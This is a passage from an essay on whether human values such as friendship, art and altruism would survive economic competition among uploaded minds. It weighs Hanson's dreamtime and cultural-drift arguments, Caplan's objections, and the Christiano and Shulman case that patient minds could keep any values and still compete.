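The argument that friendship would survive is somewhat better. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at once, and he expects team members in the largest labour markets to socialize mostly with each other and to end or retire together. If a team worked well partly because its members liked each other, every copy of the team would begin with those friendships in place. An upload might then have close friends for its whole existence. But it would not have chosen them in any ordinary sense, and it might have no time for anyone else.

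### Art and play as costly signals

People dance, tell jokes, write poems and play sport, although none of this is useful in a narrow sense. Bostrom points out that our Pleistocene ancestors had similar habits, so modern wealth can't be the whole explanation. Another explanation is that these activities are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, so a peahen who prefers long tails ends up with fitter mates. Similarly, a witty poem might be evidence of intelligence because a dull person would struggle to write one. Uploads would also want to know who was clever or dependable, so they might keep art and play for this reason even if they had no other use for them.

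One of Bostrom's three objections is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates to reproduce. This is probably the weakest of the three, because people also show off to allies, rivals and employers.

He also expects that proving one's qualities will take fewer resources. Professional lenders already look at bank statements rather than at a borrower's watch. An upload could hire an auditing firm to inspect it directly and certify that it had some ability. The certificate would be as hard to fake as a good poem, but an honest upload would need far fewer resources to obtain it. Copying makes this objection stronger, since an employer could look up how a thousand other copies of the same lawyer had performed. Hanson similarly expects in his book that uploads will show off less than people do now, because they will be poorer and know each other better.

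Finally, a costly signal need not have any value in itself. Bostrom's example is the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Uploads might compete through equally wasteful displays that give nobody pleasure. The signalling argument therefore gives some reason to expect extravagance, but no particular reason to expect it to take enjoyable forms such as music.

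Even if the signals did take the form of art, there might be few artists. Hanson suggests that clans would pay for young members to do impressive things, which many older copies could then brag about. A million uploaded accountants might need only one concert pianist in their clan as evidence of their talent.

Art could survive for reasons other than signalling. Hanson expects a revival of ritual, perhaps with more group singing, and he thinks uploads would spend their leisure in very beautiful virtual places. Enjoying art seems much more likely to survive than making it, because once somebody has designed a digital garden or symphony, copying it takes almost no resources. This might satisfy someone who cares mainly about beautiful surroundings, but probably not someone who values amateur painting for the sake of the painter.

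### Whether poor uploads would live well

Hanson thinks the lives of poor uploads would be quite tolerable. They might work 12 hours a day, but they wouldn't be hungry or sick, and automation would leave them with jobs that were at least modestly challenging. Most other uploads would be poor too, so poverty would carry less stigma than it does in rich societies, and they could look forward to a comfortable retirement. Such long hours have a precedent. Hanson notes in an Overcoming Bias post, *Caplan on Age of Em*, that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850.

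In his review for Econlib, Caplan asks why the uploads' creators wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death to make them work harder. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work. He thinks uploads are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody motivates those people with torture.

In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answers that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He offers Stalin's nuclear scientists as a counterexample, since they produced a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. This is only one case, and American scientists had already built a bomb without any such threat, so it is hard to tell how much the fear contributed.

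Caplan's more interesting argument is about information. Slave owners often did not know how much each person could produce. If they had threatened to kill everyone who fell short of the 90th percentile, they would have had to kill 90% of their workers, so they often used rewards as well. In a later post for Econlib, Caplan argues that copying would solve this problem. An employer could create a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and demand the same from every other copy.

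Hanson asks whether torture would make anyone more productive in the long run, but that question doesn't apply to a spur that exists for only an afternoon. He gives a better reply in another Overcoming Bias post, *The Future of Slavery*, which reviews the economics of slavery. Owners relied on pain and close control for work such as mining and picking cotton. For complex jobs, or jobs where a slave could easily escape or sabotage the work, they more often allowed some discretion and let the slave keep part of the income. Hanson expects most upload jobs to be complex. He concedes that full control might be efficient for some jobs, and that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill all of those jobs.

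### Which people employers would copy

Caplan's other objection is that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans: humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on making them obey. He thinks discussing the love lives of such uploads is silly. He doubts that uploads would be conscious anyway, so this prospect troubles him less than it troubles Alexander.

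The economists Caplan and Hanson agree that employers would want whichever uploads were most productive, but Caplan assumes that uploads would be like robots. He checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson went through the same claims in an Overcoming Bias post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, and put the figure at 63%, attributing half of the disagreements to the robot assumption. He says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he asks Caplan to name any who are. In his review of slavery, Hanson adds that docility is most strongly associated with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive, though it is also associated with agreeableness, which tends to help.

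Hanson has the better evidence about typical workers, but employers would be looking for exceptional ones. He expects copies of about a thousand people to make up most of the workforce. Even if people with warm friendships and outside interests generally make better lawyers, there could be a rare, brilliant lawyer who cares about nothing except contracts. Employers would need only one such person, because if she did slightly better work than her rivals, her copies could take over the profession.

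The repair argument does not help here. Engineers might struggle to remove love or curiosity from a mind, but they could instead copy people who already have little interest in romance or art, which would require no understanding of the brain. Whether these copies would outcompete other uploads depends on the job. Hanson is probably right that single-minded obedience is a handicap in management or research, but Caplan's case is stronger for routine work, if automation leaves any for uploads to do. Even a small share of such work would matter, because 1% of a trillion uploads would be ten billion minds, more than the number of people alive today.

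## The dreamtime view that present values depend on temporary wealth

Hanson expects competition to preserve whatever helps a mind work, but he thinks that much of what people value today does not help, and that they can afford it only because they live in an unusually rich period. He made this argument in a blog essay, *This is the Dream Time* (Hanson, 2009). Hanson names the present after the dreamtime of Aboriginal Australian tradition, whose events established the values and laws of Aboriginal society.

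His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economic growth can't continue at anything like its present rate forever.
2. If people are free to reproduce, some groups will eventually grow faster than the economy.
3. Income per person will then fall back to near subsistence.
4. People near subsistence can't afford to act on beliefs and values that cost them much, so those who do will leave fewer descendants.

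The last claim is the one that connects wealth to values, and Hanson mostly takes it for granted.

### Why growth would end

If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor of about 10^3010. Hanson rounds this to 10^3000 and compares it with the roughly 10^70 atoms in the galaxy. At that rate, income would grow by a factor of 10^70 in only about 23,000 years.

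Income measures value rather than matter, and a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one, so income could keep growing for some time after people ran out of new matter to use. But for growth to last a million years, each atom in the galaxy would have to yield about 10^2940 times the world's present income. It is hard to believe growth could go that far, though the calculation doesn't show when it would slow.

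Hanson's evidence for the second claim is that some groups still have large families in rich countries. In 2009 he named the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons. He now more often mentions the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), who he says have been doubling every twenty years. A group of one million growing at that rate would number about 33 billion after three centuries. However, Hanson says the world economy has been doubling in slightly less than twenty years, so these groups are not outgrowing it yet. They would make the world poor only after economic growth had slowed.

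For uploads, the dreamtime could end long before anyone ran out of atoms. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Hanson, 2024) suggests that an economy of digital minds might double every few months, but that people could copy the minds much faster. If regulation allowed this, wages would soon fall to subsistence.

### What Hanson counts as a delusion

Hanson uses "delusions" to mean both wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values, as long as they have real consequences, but the two are quite different. Someone who pays for a useless medicine is wrong about what it does, and evidence might change their mind. A preference for one child instead of eight is non-adaptive but need not rest on any false belief.

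Hanson gives several reasons why the present is so full of delusions, two of them about wealth. Wealth protects people from their own mistakes, so they can live long and happily while acting on crazy beliefs. People also seem to have evolved to show off more in good times, and by ancestral standards the whole modern era is a very good time. Few of our ancestors' possessions would have lasted until the next bad spell, but allies and a good reputation would, so it made sense to invest in those. Hanson thinks this is why people who feel well off spend more on leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism.

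The remaining causes have more to do with how quickly the world has changed:

- Knowledge has grown so fast that many people think anything is possible.
- People deceive themselves about their motives in order to impress others. They think they pay doctors to make a relative well, for example, when they are partly showing that they care. Such illusions did little harm in the world they evolved for, but they are less suited to this one.
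- Modern life requires more abstract thinking, which Hanson believes evolved more for looking good than for being right.
- Drugs and professionally made art are now available all day, whereas our ancestors enjoyed such things occasionally and in safe places, such as around a campfire.
- Expert writers and speakers are far more persuasive than anyone in an ancestral band.

Most of these causes would still be present in a poor society of uploads. Its virtual entertainment would probably be better than any that exists now, and its experts at least as persuasive. Hanson expects our descendants to enjoy fantasy worlds while understanding that they are not real, but he doesn't explain why they would understand this. His argument is stronger if they are still easy to fool but no longer have the wealth to protect them from the consequences.

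He expects these descendants to find it odd that we had small families, spent so much on medicine that did not make us healthier and education that did not make us more productive, and bought products because of the sort of person shown in the advertisement. His list also includes adolescent mating patterns, extreme differences between masculine and feminine personalities, unusually fierce warriors, strange religious and political beliefs, and democracy, which he thinks favours the passing thoughts of the median voter over the considered opinions of experts.

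Many readers would be glad to lose some of what Hanson lists, but the list includes leisure, charity and morals, which he says people spend more on in good times, and art, which he counts among the stimuli that lead people astray. It does not include love, friendship, honesty or consciousness. Hanson gives reason to think that people would devote much less to the things he lists, but not that any of them would disappear completely.

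Hanson expects people in this poorer future to be "basically happy", unlike Bostrom's worker on the treadmill. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, though he compares them to our foraging ancestors, who also lived near subsistence and whose behaviour suited their world. He imagines that they will enjoy tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long, slow, adaptive ages ahead and failed to prevent them. If Hanson is right, someone who judges the future by how its inhabitants feel has little reason to regret the end of the dreamtime.

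### From delusion to drift

Ten years later, in *Dreamtime Social Games*, Hanson argues that safety changes what people admire. Hunters gain status during a famine and warriors during a war. When a society feels secure, status depends more on beauty, wit, artistic taste and who likes whom. He considers the court at Versailles and the offices of Google similar for this reason. On this account, poverty could change values without anyone dying out, because the same people would start admiring different things.

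Since about 2023 he has worried less about delusion and more about what he calls cultural drift. In a 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says a culture can change because selection favours the new version or because people are following an evolved response to their circumstances. Any other change is drift, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be adaptive. His example is corporate culture, which tends to get worse and which managers usually fail to fix despite their great power and strong incentives. Industries improve anyway because better firms replace the bad ones.

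*Our Big Oops* (Hanson, 2025) applies this to whole societies. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that went wrong. Today, Hanson argues, a single, fast-changing elite culture dominates the world, and cultures rarely die. Selection still works well on technology and business practices, which people can vary individually, but badly on norms that everyone is under pressure to share, such as those about marriage, work and children. Some of these norms may be changing at random, while others may be returning to a forager style that farming had suppressed, with more leisure and travel and less religion and self-control.

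In 2009 Hanson expected adaptive behaviour to return as growth ended and then last. He now expects population and the economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Groups like the Amish would take over within a few centuries, become rich and peaceful, and start to drift in turn. In October 2026 he warned that civilizations might keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

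*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by a blogger who had interviewed Hanson, calls the collapse of innovation the weakest step in his argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, but the economist Charles Jones says his own model's results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson admires, think that universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI would keep growth going. He doubts that it will arrive in time, but he now seems likely to be wrong.

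Hanson's main evidence for drift is falling fertility, which was also his main example of a dreamtime delusion. If people have small families because they are rich enough to ignore their reproductive interests, fertility should stay high in poorer countries. But Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reports that the recent decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. He attributes the decline to modern conditions that make it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third. For rich countries, Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, emphasize changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure, which have made parenthood less central to adult life.

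Both findings fit the drift thesis better than they fit the original essay. They also suggest that a fall in income alone might not bring back large families, since people can evidently acquire a non-adaptive norm without first becoming rich.

Drift has also given Hanson a reason to welcome uploads, because competition among digital minds would restore the selection that he thinks human cultures have lost. He is less sure that digital cultures would vary, since easy communication would push them towards a single culture, although different groups might handle the transition differently. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that people might let capitalism shape the culture of AIs or ems more freely than they let it shape their own. This would fail if people loved digital minds enough to protect them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture by law.

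A reader's comment under that post complains that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several different senses. A culture can spread without helping its members have children, and a digital mind can make money for its owner without doing either. The commenter points out that modern capitalism has very low birth rates. Low birth rates would matter less for uploads, because lenders would pay for more copies of whoever was profitable. But the winning cultures would then be those that suited employers and lenders, and they might not resemble the peasant cultures that Hanson thinks selection kept adaptive.

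Uploads might not be clear-headed either. Hanson's 2009 essay ends with adaptation restoring a sensible relation between behaviour and reality. Yet in *Pay Pariah Cults?* he fears that the cultures that replace ours may discard open inquiry, the value he holds most dear, and warns that values will vanish unless people tie them to an "adaptive package". The later view is more plausible because, as he noted in 2009, our foraging ancestors had many illusions that rarely did them much harm. Selection would weed out uploads whose mistakes put them at a serious disadvantage, but not those whose mistakes did little harm or helped them compete.

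### Other accounts of values and material conditions

Several writers with no particular interest in uploads also think that values depend on material conditions. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, traces values to how societies capture energy. He recalls that on a dig in Greece in 1982, an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey.

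Morris attributes his surprise to having grown up in a society that runs on fossil fuels. In his scheme, foragers value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence, farmers value hierarchy and tolerate less, and users of fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little. These values spread through competition. Pitetti (2017) explains in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that farming communities with hierarchical values were more likely to survive than those without them, so nearly all farming societies ended up with such values.

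Morris and Hanson agree that today's values may not last, but they disagree about why people hold them. Morris thinks democracy and gender equality are widespread because they work well in a fossil-fuel society, and that people will probably abandon them when energy capture changes again. Hanson thinks democracy is popular because rich societies can afford it. Morris's history also poses a problem for the dreamtime view, because foragers and farmers both lived near subsistence but had opposite attitudes to hierarchy. Predicting uploads' values would therefore require knowing what kind of organization made them productive, not just that they were poor. However, Morris's comparisons cover only hierarchy and violence, and he only suspects that other values would follow a similar pattern.

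The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, make a narrower claim about inclusive morality, which extends moral concern beyond one's own group. They call it a luxury good because it is likely to be common and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. They argue that signs of threat from outsiders trigger exclusive morality, much as signs of predators cause some water fleas to grow armour. Moral gains can therefore erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have.

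Hanson's uploads are poor but never hungry or sick. They might stay generous on very low incomes if hunger and disease are what make people hostile to outsiders, but they might not if fear of losing one's livelihood has the same effect. Buchanan later gave a more demanding account of the luxury, which, according to *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate*, requires a considerable surplus of reproductive success. That paper disputes the idea on moral grounds. An economy that kept adding copies until each could barely pay for its hardware would have little surplus of any kind.

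Using surveys from many countries, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that people who can take survival for granted put more weight on self-expression and personal freedom. Inglehart also argued that people form these priorities mostly while growing up and largely keep them as adults. If so, uploads scanned from adults who grew up in rich countries might keep their priorities through a long period of poverty. Their copies would skip childhood, so no new generation would grow up poor and replace them. Any change in priorities would have to come from selection among the copies or deliberate editing.

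### Whether the wealth has to end

Assadi concedes that modern societies often do things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would help their economies. But he gives two reasons to think that competition is only temporarily weak. One is that growth will reach a limit and population will catch up, but this is Hanson's own argument, so it adds no independent support.

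His other reason is that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to keep up. An institution that suits one level of technology may not have time to spread before the next level arrives. If technology eventually stops changing, the best-adapted institutions will have enough time to spread. Hanson expects uploads' technology to advance very quickly too, so selection could keep up among them only if they copy and replace each other faster than their economy changes.

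A commenter on the 2009 essay objected that people might not stay free to reproduce, since whoever is in charge has good reason to restrict reproduction once it causes problems. Some parts of the universe might then be crowded and poor while others stayed rich. Hanson allows for this, saying that only strong central controls could prevent a return to subsistence. But the controls would have to last a very long time, because in an economy that had stopped growing, even a population that doubled once in a thousand years would eventually use up any surplus. Regions that restricted copying would also need to keep out the regions that didn't.

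Assadi thinks future technology might make such durable control possible. Rulers who didn't age would not need successors, who often have different values. Artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, might preserve a detailed record of a society's values and enforce its rules indefinitely. If the AI's goals drifted, its operators could reset it to an earlier state. These arrangements would protect the values of whoever set them up, which might not be the values most people would want to keep.

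### Whether fast-growing groups keep their members and norms

The human version of Hanson's argument also depends on children inheriting their parents' taste for large families, but on average they hardly do. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with only about 4% higher fertility among people aged 40 and over. At that rate, someone with six siblings would have roughly 22% more children than someone with one, or 2.2 children rather than 1.8. Averages across whole countries may be a poor guide to the Amish, who work hard to keep their children in the community, but they show that having a large family is not enough by itself to pass on the taste for one.

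*Considerations on Cultural Drift* makes the related point that unless a community is very insular, its children will join the surrounding culture. By some counts, according to the paper, about a tenth of Americans are descended from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*, a strict and fertile group. Very few of those descendants live like Puritans, so having many descendants did not preserve the group's norms.

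Models of cultural evolution help explain when norms would spread along with the people who hold them. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which 80% of people initially prefer small families. If children inherit their parents' preferences faithfully, the preference for large families inevitably takes over. Low fertility can last only if new lifestyles that encourage small families keep appearing, so that children from large families can keep switching to them.

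Human families pass on their values poorly, but a copy of an upload would start with exactly the same attitudes to work, leisure and making more copies as its original. Poor inheritance of values is therefore a fairly strong objection to Hanson's forecast for humans, but a much weaker one to his forecast for uploads.

### Values that cost very little

A non-adaptive value can also survive because it costs little money. The hypothetical contract lawyer's hardware and power cost $5,000 a year. If she believes that the law is a noble calling, the belief takes up no time, and no employer has any reason to remove it. If she spends 1% of her running time writing poems, they cost her $50 a year. A rival who didn't write poems could undercut her by that amount, but a client might well not switch lawyers to save so little.

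Hanson's estimate that wages could be up to four times the cost of hardware leaves some room for this. A lawyer in a less crowded speciality might earn $10,000 and could pay for many hours of poetry. Her lineage would grow more slowly than one that spent the same money on new copies, and even a small disadvantage could become large over enough rounds of copying. Loyalties, tastes and beliefs that take almost no running time could last much longer than pursuits that take hours, such as painting or looking after a friend.

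## The case that patient minds could keep any values and still compete

According to the patience view, minds with almost any values could compete, because what a mind ultimately wants need not affect how hard it works and saves in the meantime. For example, an uploaded lawyer who loves poetry could put off writing it this year, save the $50 her poems would cost, and keep up with rivals who don't care about poetry. She could then write far more of it once she was rich.

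The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the general argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about space colonization the year before. Both argue that even strong selection would favour patience and the accurate copying of values, rather than selfishness or joylessness.

### Why selection might favour patience

Suppose one mind wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Christiano points out that the first would be foolish to start making people happy straight away while the second took over everything else. It would do better to gather resources just as eagerly, or join with others to stop its rival, and spend its share later. Both minds have the same reasons to survive, acquire resources and defend themselves. If they do these things equally well, selection does not favour either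 set of values.

Selection can still favour patient minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough that her wealth grows by only 3% a year. After a century the first is about seven times as rich as the second, and after five centuries about 15,000 times as rich. Christiano expects something similar in population and politics, since people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, or may work on shaping institutions instead of winning current disputes.

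History does not look much like this, and Christiano gives two explanations. The first is that animals act on drives and habits rather than working backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiply are those whose drives happen to make them multiply. Similarly, human organizations that don't value growth for its own sake struggle to pursue it as a means without compromising what they do value. The second is that people pass on their values badly. Parents can't choose what their children will care about, and as a foundation keeps hiring, it gradually takes on the values of whoever is available to hire. Copying would remove much of the second obstacle but not the first, because an upload of a short-sighted person would still be short-sighted.

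Patient minds are not necessarily kind, so Christiano needs a further argument to reach an optimistic conclusion. He observes that people's wishes for the far future tend to be fairly generous. Few want a large fraction of civilization's resources for themselves, and people seem to care about a wider circle once their own basic needs are met. He guesses that, by his own standards, a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his values alone, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that he bases these impressions mostly on academics and intellectuals.

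Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people are likely to aim at what is good, gives some reason to doubt that wealth makes people generous. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagines two advanced civilizations that start near each other and expand into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would keep up almost perfectly, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. In Bostrom's version of such a contest, by contrast, the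 eudaemonic agents lose because their rivals reach the unclaimed territory first.

Both civilizations would send out probes that land, build more probes and send those on. Any such probe needs an AI to guide it, star maps and a huge store of technical information. Shulman estimates that an instruction to create good lives eventually, or just to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to the stored data. Since data would be only a small part of a probe's mass, he supposes that the instruction slows the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four days' travel at close to light speed. Chance differences, such as the spacing of stars or a meteorite strike, would matter far more.

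Shulman expects the race to end after a few billion light-years, too soon for a handicap this small to matter, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. In an endless race, the handicap would be decisive. If the two civilizations began 10 light-years apart and travelled a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything.

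The Locusts might also gain speed by wasting resources, for example by taking whole solar systems apart for fuel. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do the same at first if it helped enough, because more territory would eventually mean more good lives. As the universe filled up, they would have less reason to burn fuel because fewer places would be left to reach, so they could leave the last systems they colonized intact. The competition would use up some of their resources, but they would still have a large share of the universe to use for what they care about.

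Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, had already modelled colonists at the edge of such a wave, hindered only by nature and each other. Commenting on Shulman's argument, he agreed that a patient civilization could end up with much of whatever nobody had burned, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a good reply about probes, but uploads start as copies of humans, so the problem of finding a patient enough human may still apply to them.

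### What has to go right

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith calls the general principle the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do and behave differently only at the end. Carlsmith suspects it may be false in important ways. Some agents will refuse to lie, steal or exploit anyone, while their rivals may be willing to. Others will stop to ask whether a strategy causes suffering while a less thoughtful rival goes ahead.

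The assumption also requires minds that can plan over very long periods. Hanson agrees with Christiano about where selection is heading. In *Long Views Are Coming* he predicts that organizations able to care about and plan for the distant future will eventually dominate, which he thinks would be very good. But he says that human organizations can reliably manage only modest plans lasting a few years. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* notes that projects costing over a billion dollars together take up 8% of world production, and that they usually run late, go over budget and cost more than they are worth.

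Hanson's other evidence is that financial returns have long been well above the rate of economic growth. An organization that reinvested its returns should have been able to buy influence over the future cheaply, yet few have. He suggests that cultures learned not to leave large savings in human hands, because the people in charge would steal the money or waste it on bad plans. Instead, he suggests, cultures invested in things that are harder to steal, such as converts and children.

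Biology may explain some of the impatience. A child shares only half of a parent's genes, so Hanson reasons that evolved parents should value benefits to the next generation about half as much as benefits to themselves. If a generation is 25 years, that is a discount of nearly 3% a year. Uploads who reproduce by copying would have no such reason to discount. But they would begin with human habits, and people in experiments discount the future much more steeply than 3% a year. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adults discounted it by about 33% a year on average, though that estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, $100 in ten years is worth less than $6 now. The first uploads would therefore probably include few naturally patient minds, and selection would need time to make them common.

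Patience also helps a value only if the mind still holds that value when it uses what it has saved. Shulman relies on error-correcting codes to keep a probe's instructions intact for billions of years. An uploaded lawyer's file could be stored just as safely, but she is useful because she learns, and a century of drafting contracts might leave her with no interest in poetry even if the original file survived intact. She could go back to an old backup, but she would lose whatever she had learned since. Carlsmith notes that minds that don't care whether their values drift would save the resources others use to prevent it.

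A commenter on Christiano's post asked why minds with stable values would beat, or even survive alongside, rivals that plan only over short periods and let their values drift. Christiano answered that a competitor who can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only through some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The commenter then restated the worry, saying that the kind of value-stable mind humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano's answer does not address this version, because a more efficient rival might plan well and still let its values change whenever that helps it compete. He conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance of handling that problem between 50% and 90%.

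The savings must also be safe from extortion, which Forethought describes as a greater danger to some values than to others. Someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Among uploads, the threat could be to run a million suffering copies. A mind that wanted only to grow would be immune to this extortion, while a compassionate one might lose much of its savings or see the threat carried out.

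### Which patient values would gain influence

Even if all of this went well, the patient minds might not be kind. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that far-sighted altruists could stay competitive and that selection might never eliminate them, but he still expects them to be a minority. Corporations and states are strategic too, and he does not see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them as decision-makers. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has as much reason as any altruist to plan that far ahead, and uploads with good backups might well expect to live that long.

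Tomasik guesses that the future mix of egoists and altruists will roughly resemble the mix among powerful people today. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because one can often easily construct an equally convincing argument for the opposite conclusion. He also points out that values change a great deal even when selection plays little part, so surviving altruists might care about things that today's altruists would not recognize.

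The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale, has published a more formal critique. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with an equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when its values spread faster than average. Suppose that people who care about the long term and have good values start at 1% of the population, and everyone else is short-sighted. If the patient group's values spread at a rate 50% higher, it reaches 10% of the population within five years and 60% within ten. Crawford says that with a 10% advantage the group would reach 5% within seven years, but his equation gives about 17 years.

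The result changes when Crawford adds fanatics, who care as much about the long term but have values that Christiano would reject. In his example, the well-meaning group spreads at a rate of 1.5, a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% of the population spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The well-meaning group peaks at just over 20%, and by then the fanatics make up about half.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. In another of his examples, several fanatical groups take turns spreading very fast and then decline, while the well-meaning group grows steadily and overtakes them all. The rates in these examples are invented, so they can't be used to predict who would win. But the examples do show that patience alone does very little to determine which values will spread, since the fanatics are patient too.

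Crawford also argues that people with good long-term values might lose influence because they are careful. Someone who worries about irreversible mistakes and suspects that her own moral views may be wrong will hesitate before doing anything drastic, while a short-sighted person may not. Among uploads, a lender who wants only this year's profits could still help write the laws on copying that everyone else has to live under for centuries.

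Forethought shares many of these doubts under the heading "Long views win". It accepts that free choices about saving and fertility might favour altruists, who have reason to save because they can help more people later. But someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as she wants 1,000 has just as much reason to save. People who serve a misguided ideology can also be extremely patient. And if a few early decisions determine how the future goes, patient investors may not have time to get rich.

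Trade might be quicker than saving. Someone who cares only about the next decade should be willing to sell any claim on distant galaxies very cheaply, and someone who cares about the distant future should be glad to buy it. Patient minds could then acquire much of the future within a few years instead of waiting centuries for their savings to compound. However, the claims would have to stay legally enforceable for an extremely long time, and selfish patient minds could buy them too.

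### Minds that want descendants for their own sake

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know "directly and abstractly" that they value having more descendants. He thinks that in a world that keeps changing, a mind that simply wanted descendants would be better at working out how to have them than one with humans' mess of inherited habits and desires. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

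He expects the same result under almost any social arrangement that still allows enough selection. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour minds that are good at gaining its favour. If whole teams reproduce together, it will favour teams that value reproducing. He sees no way to avoid this except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and he fears that civilization would then slowly decay.

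Christiano would reply that a mind can pursue descendants as a means to something else. The disagreement is partly about whether doing so puts the mind at a disadvantage. The poetry-loving lawyer has to keep asking whether it is time to stop saving, and she could lose a year's growth in a weak moment. A mind that wanted only copies would never face that temptation. Carlsmith describes a similar pressure, in which minds that begin to value power or growth for its own sake gain an advantage over those that value it only as a means to other things.

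The disagreement is also about whether the competition ever ends. If it does, as in Shulman's finite universe, the lawyer can safely start spending once there is nothing left to win. If it doesn't, her lineage's share of the total starts to shrink as soon as she spends time writing poetry, and Hanson's prediction looks much stronger. Hanson later added that there may be many stable outcomes, including some in which maximizing reproduction also serves other values, but he thinks it may be hard to maintain the conditions for such an outcome over long periods.

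### From interstellar probes to workers near subsistence

Unlike uploaded lawyers, Shulman's probes have no employers or lenders, and their handicap is one part in a trillion. A lawyer who spends 1% of her running time writing poems has a handicap ten billion times as large. She could avoid it by postponing the poems, but an upload economy has no obvious endpoint, like reaching the last reachable galaxy, after which she could start writing.

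Unlike a probe, she would also experience the wait. When a commenter asked whether the probes themselves might suffer, Shulman replied that machines full of engines and fuel have little room for computation. That reply doesn't apply to uploads, who consist almost entirely of computation. Hanson's typical upload runs at a thousand times human speed, so postponing poetry for ten calendar years would mean experiencing 10,000 years of drafting contracts. A copy that ended after an afternoon's work would never get to the poems. Uploads could therefore keep their love of poetry and still spend nearly all of their lives without joy.

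Poor workers may also find it harder to be patient. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that people of low socioeconomic status tend to discount the future more steeply than affluent people. This correlation does not show that poverty causes impatience, and uploads scanned from patient adults might stay patient. But as *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) points out, discounting is also a sensible response to danger, because someone who may not survive has less reason to save. According to the paper, mature civilizations would have long time horizons partly because they have made themselves safe, but a worker whose employer might stop running her next week does not have that safety.

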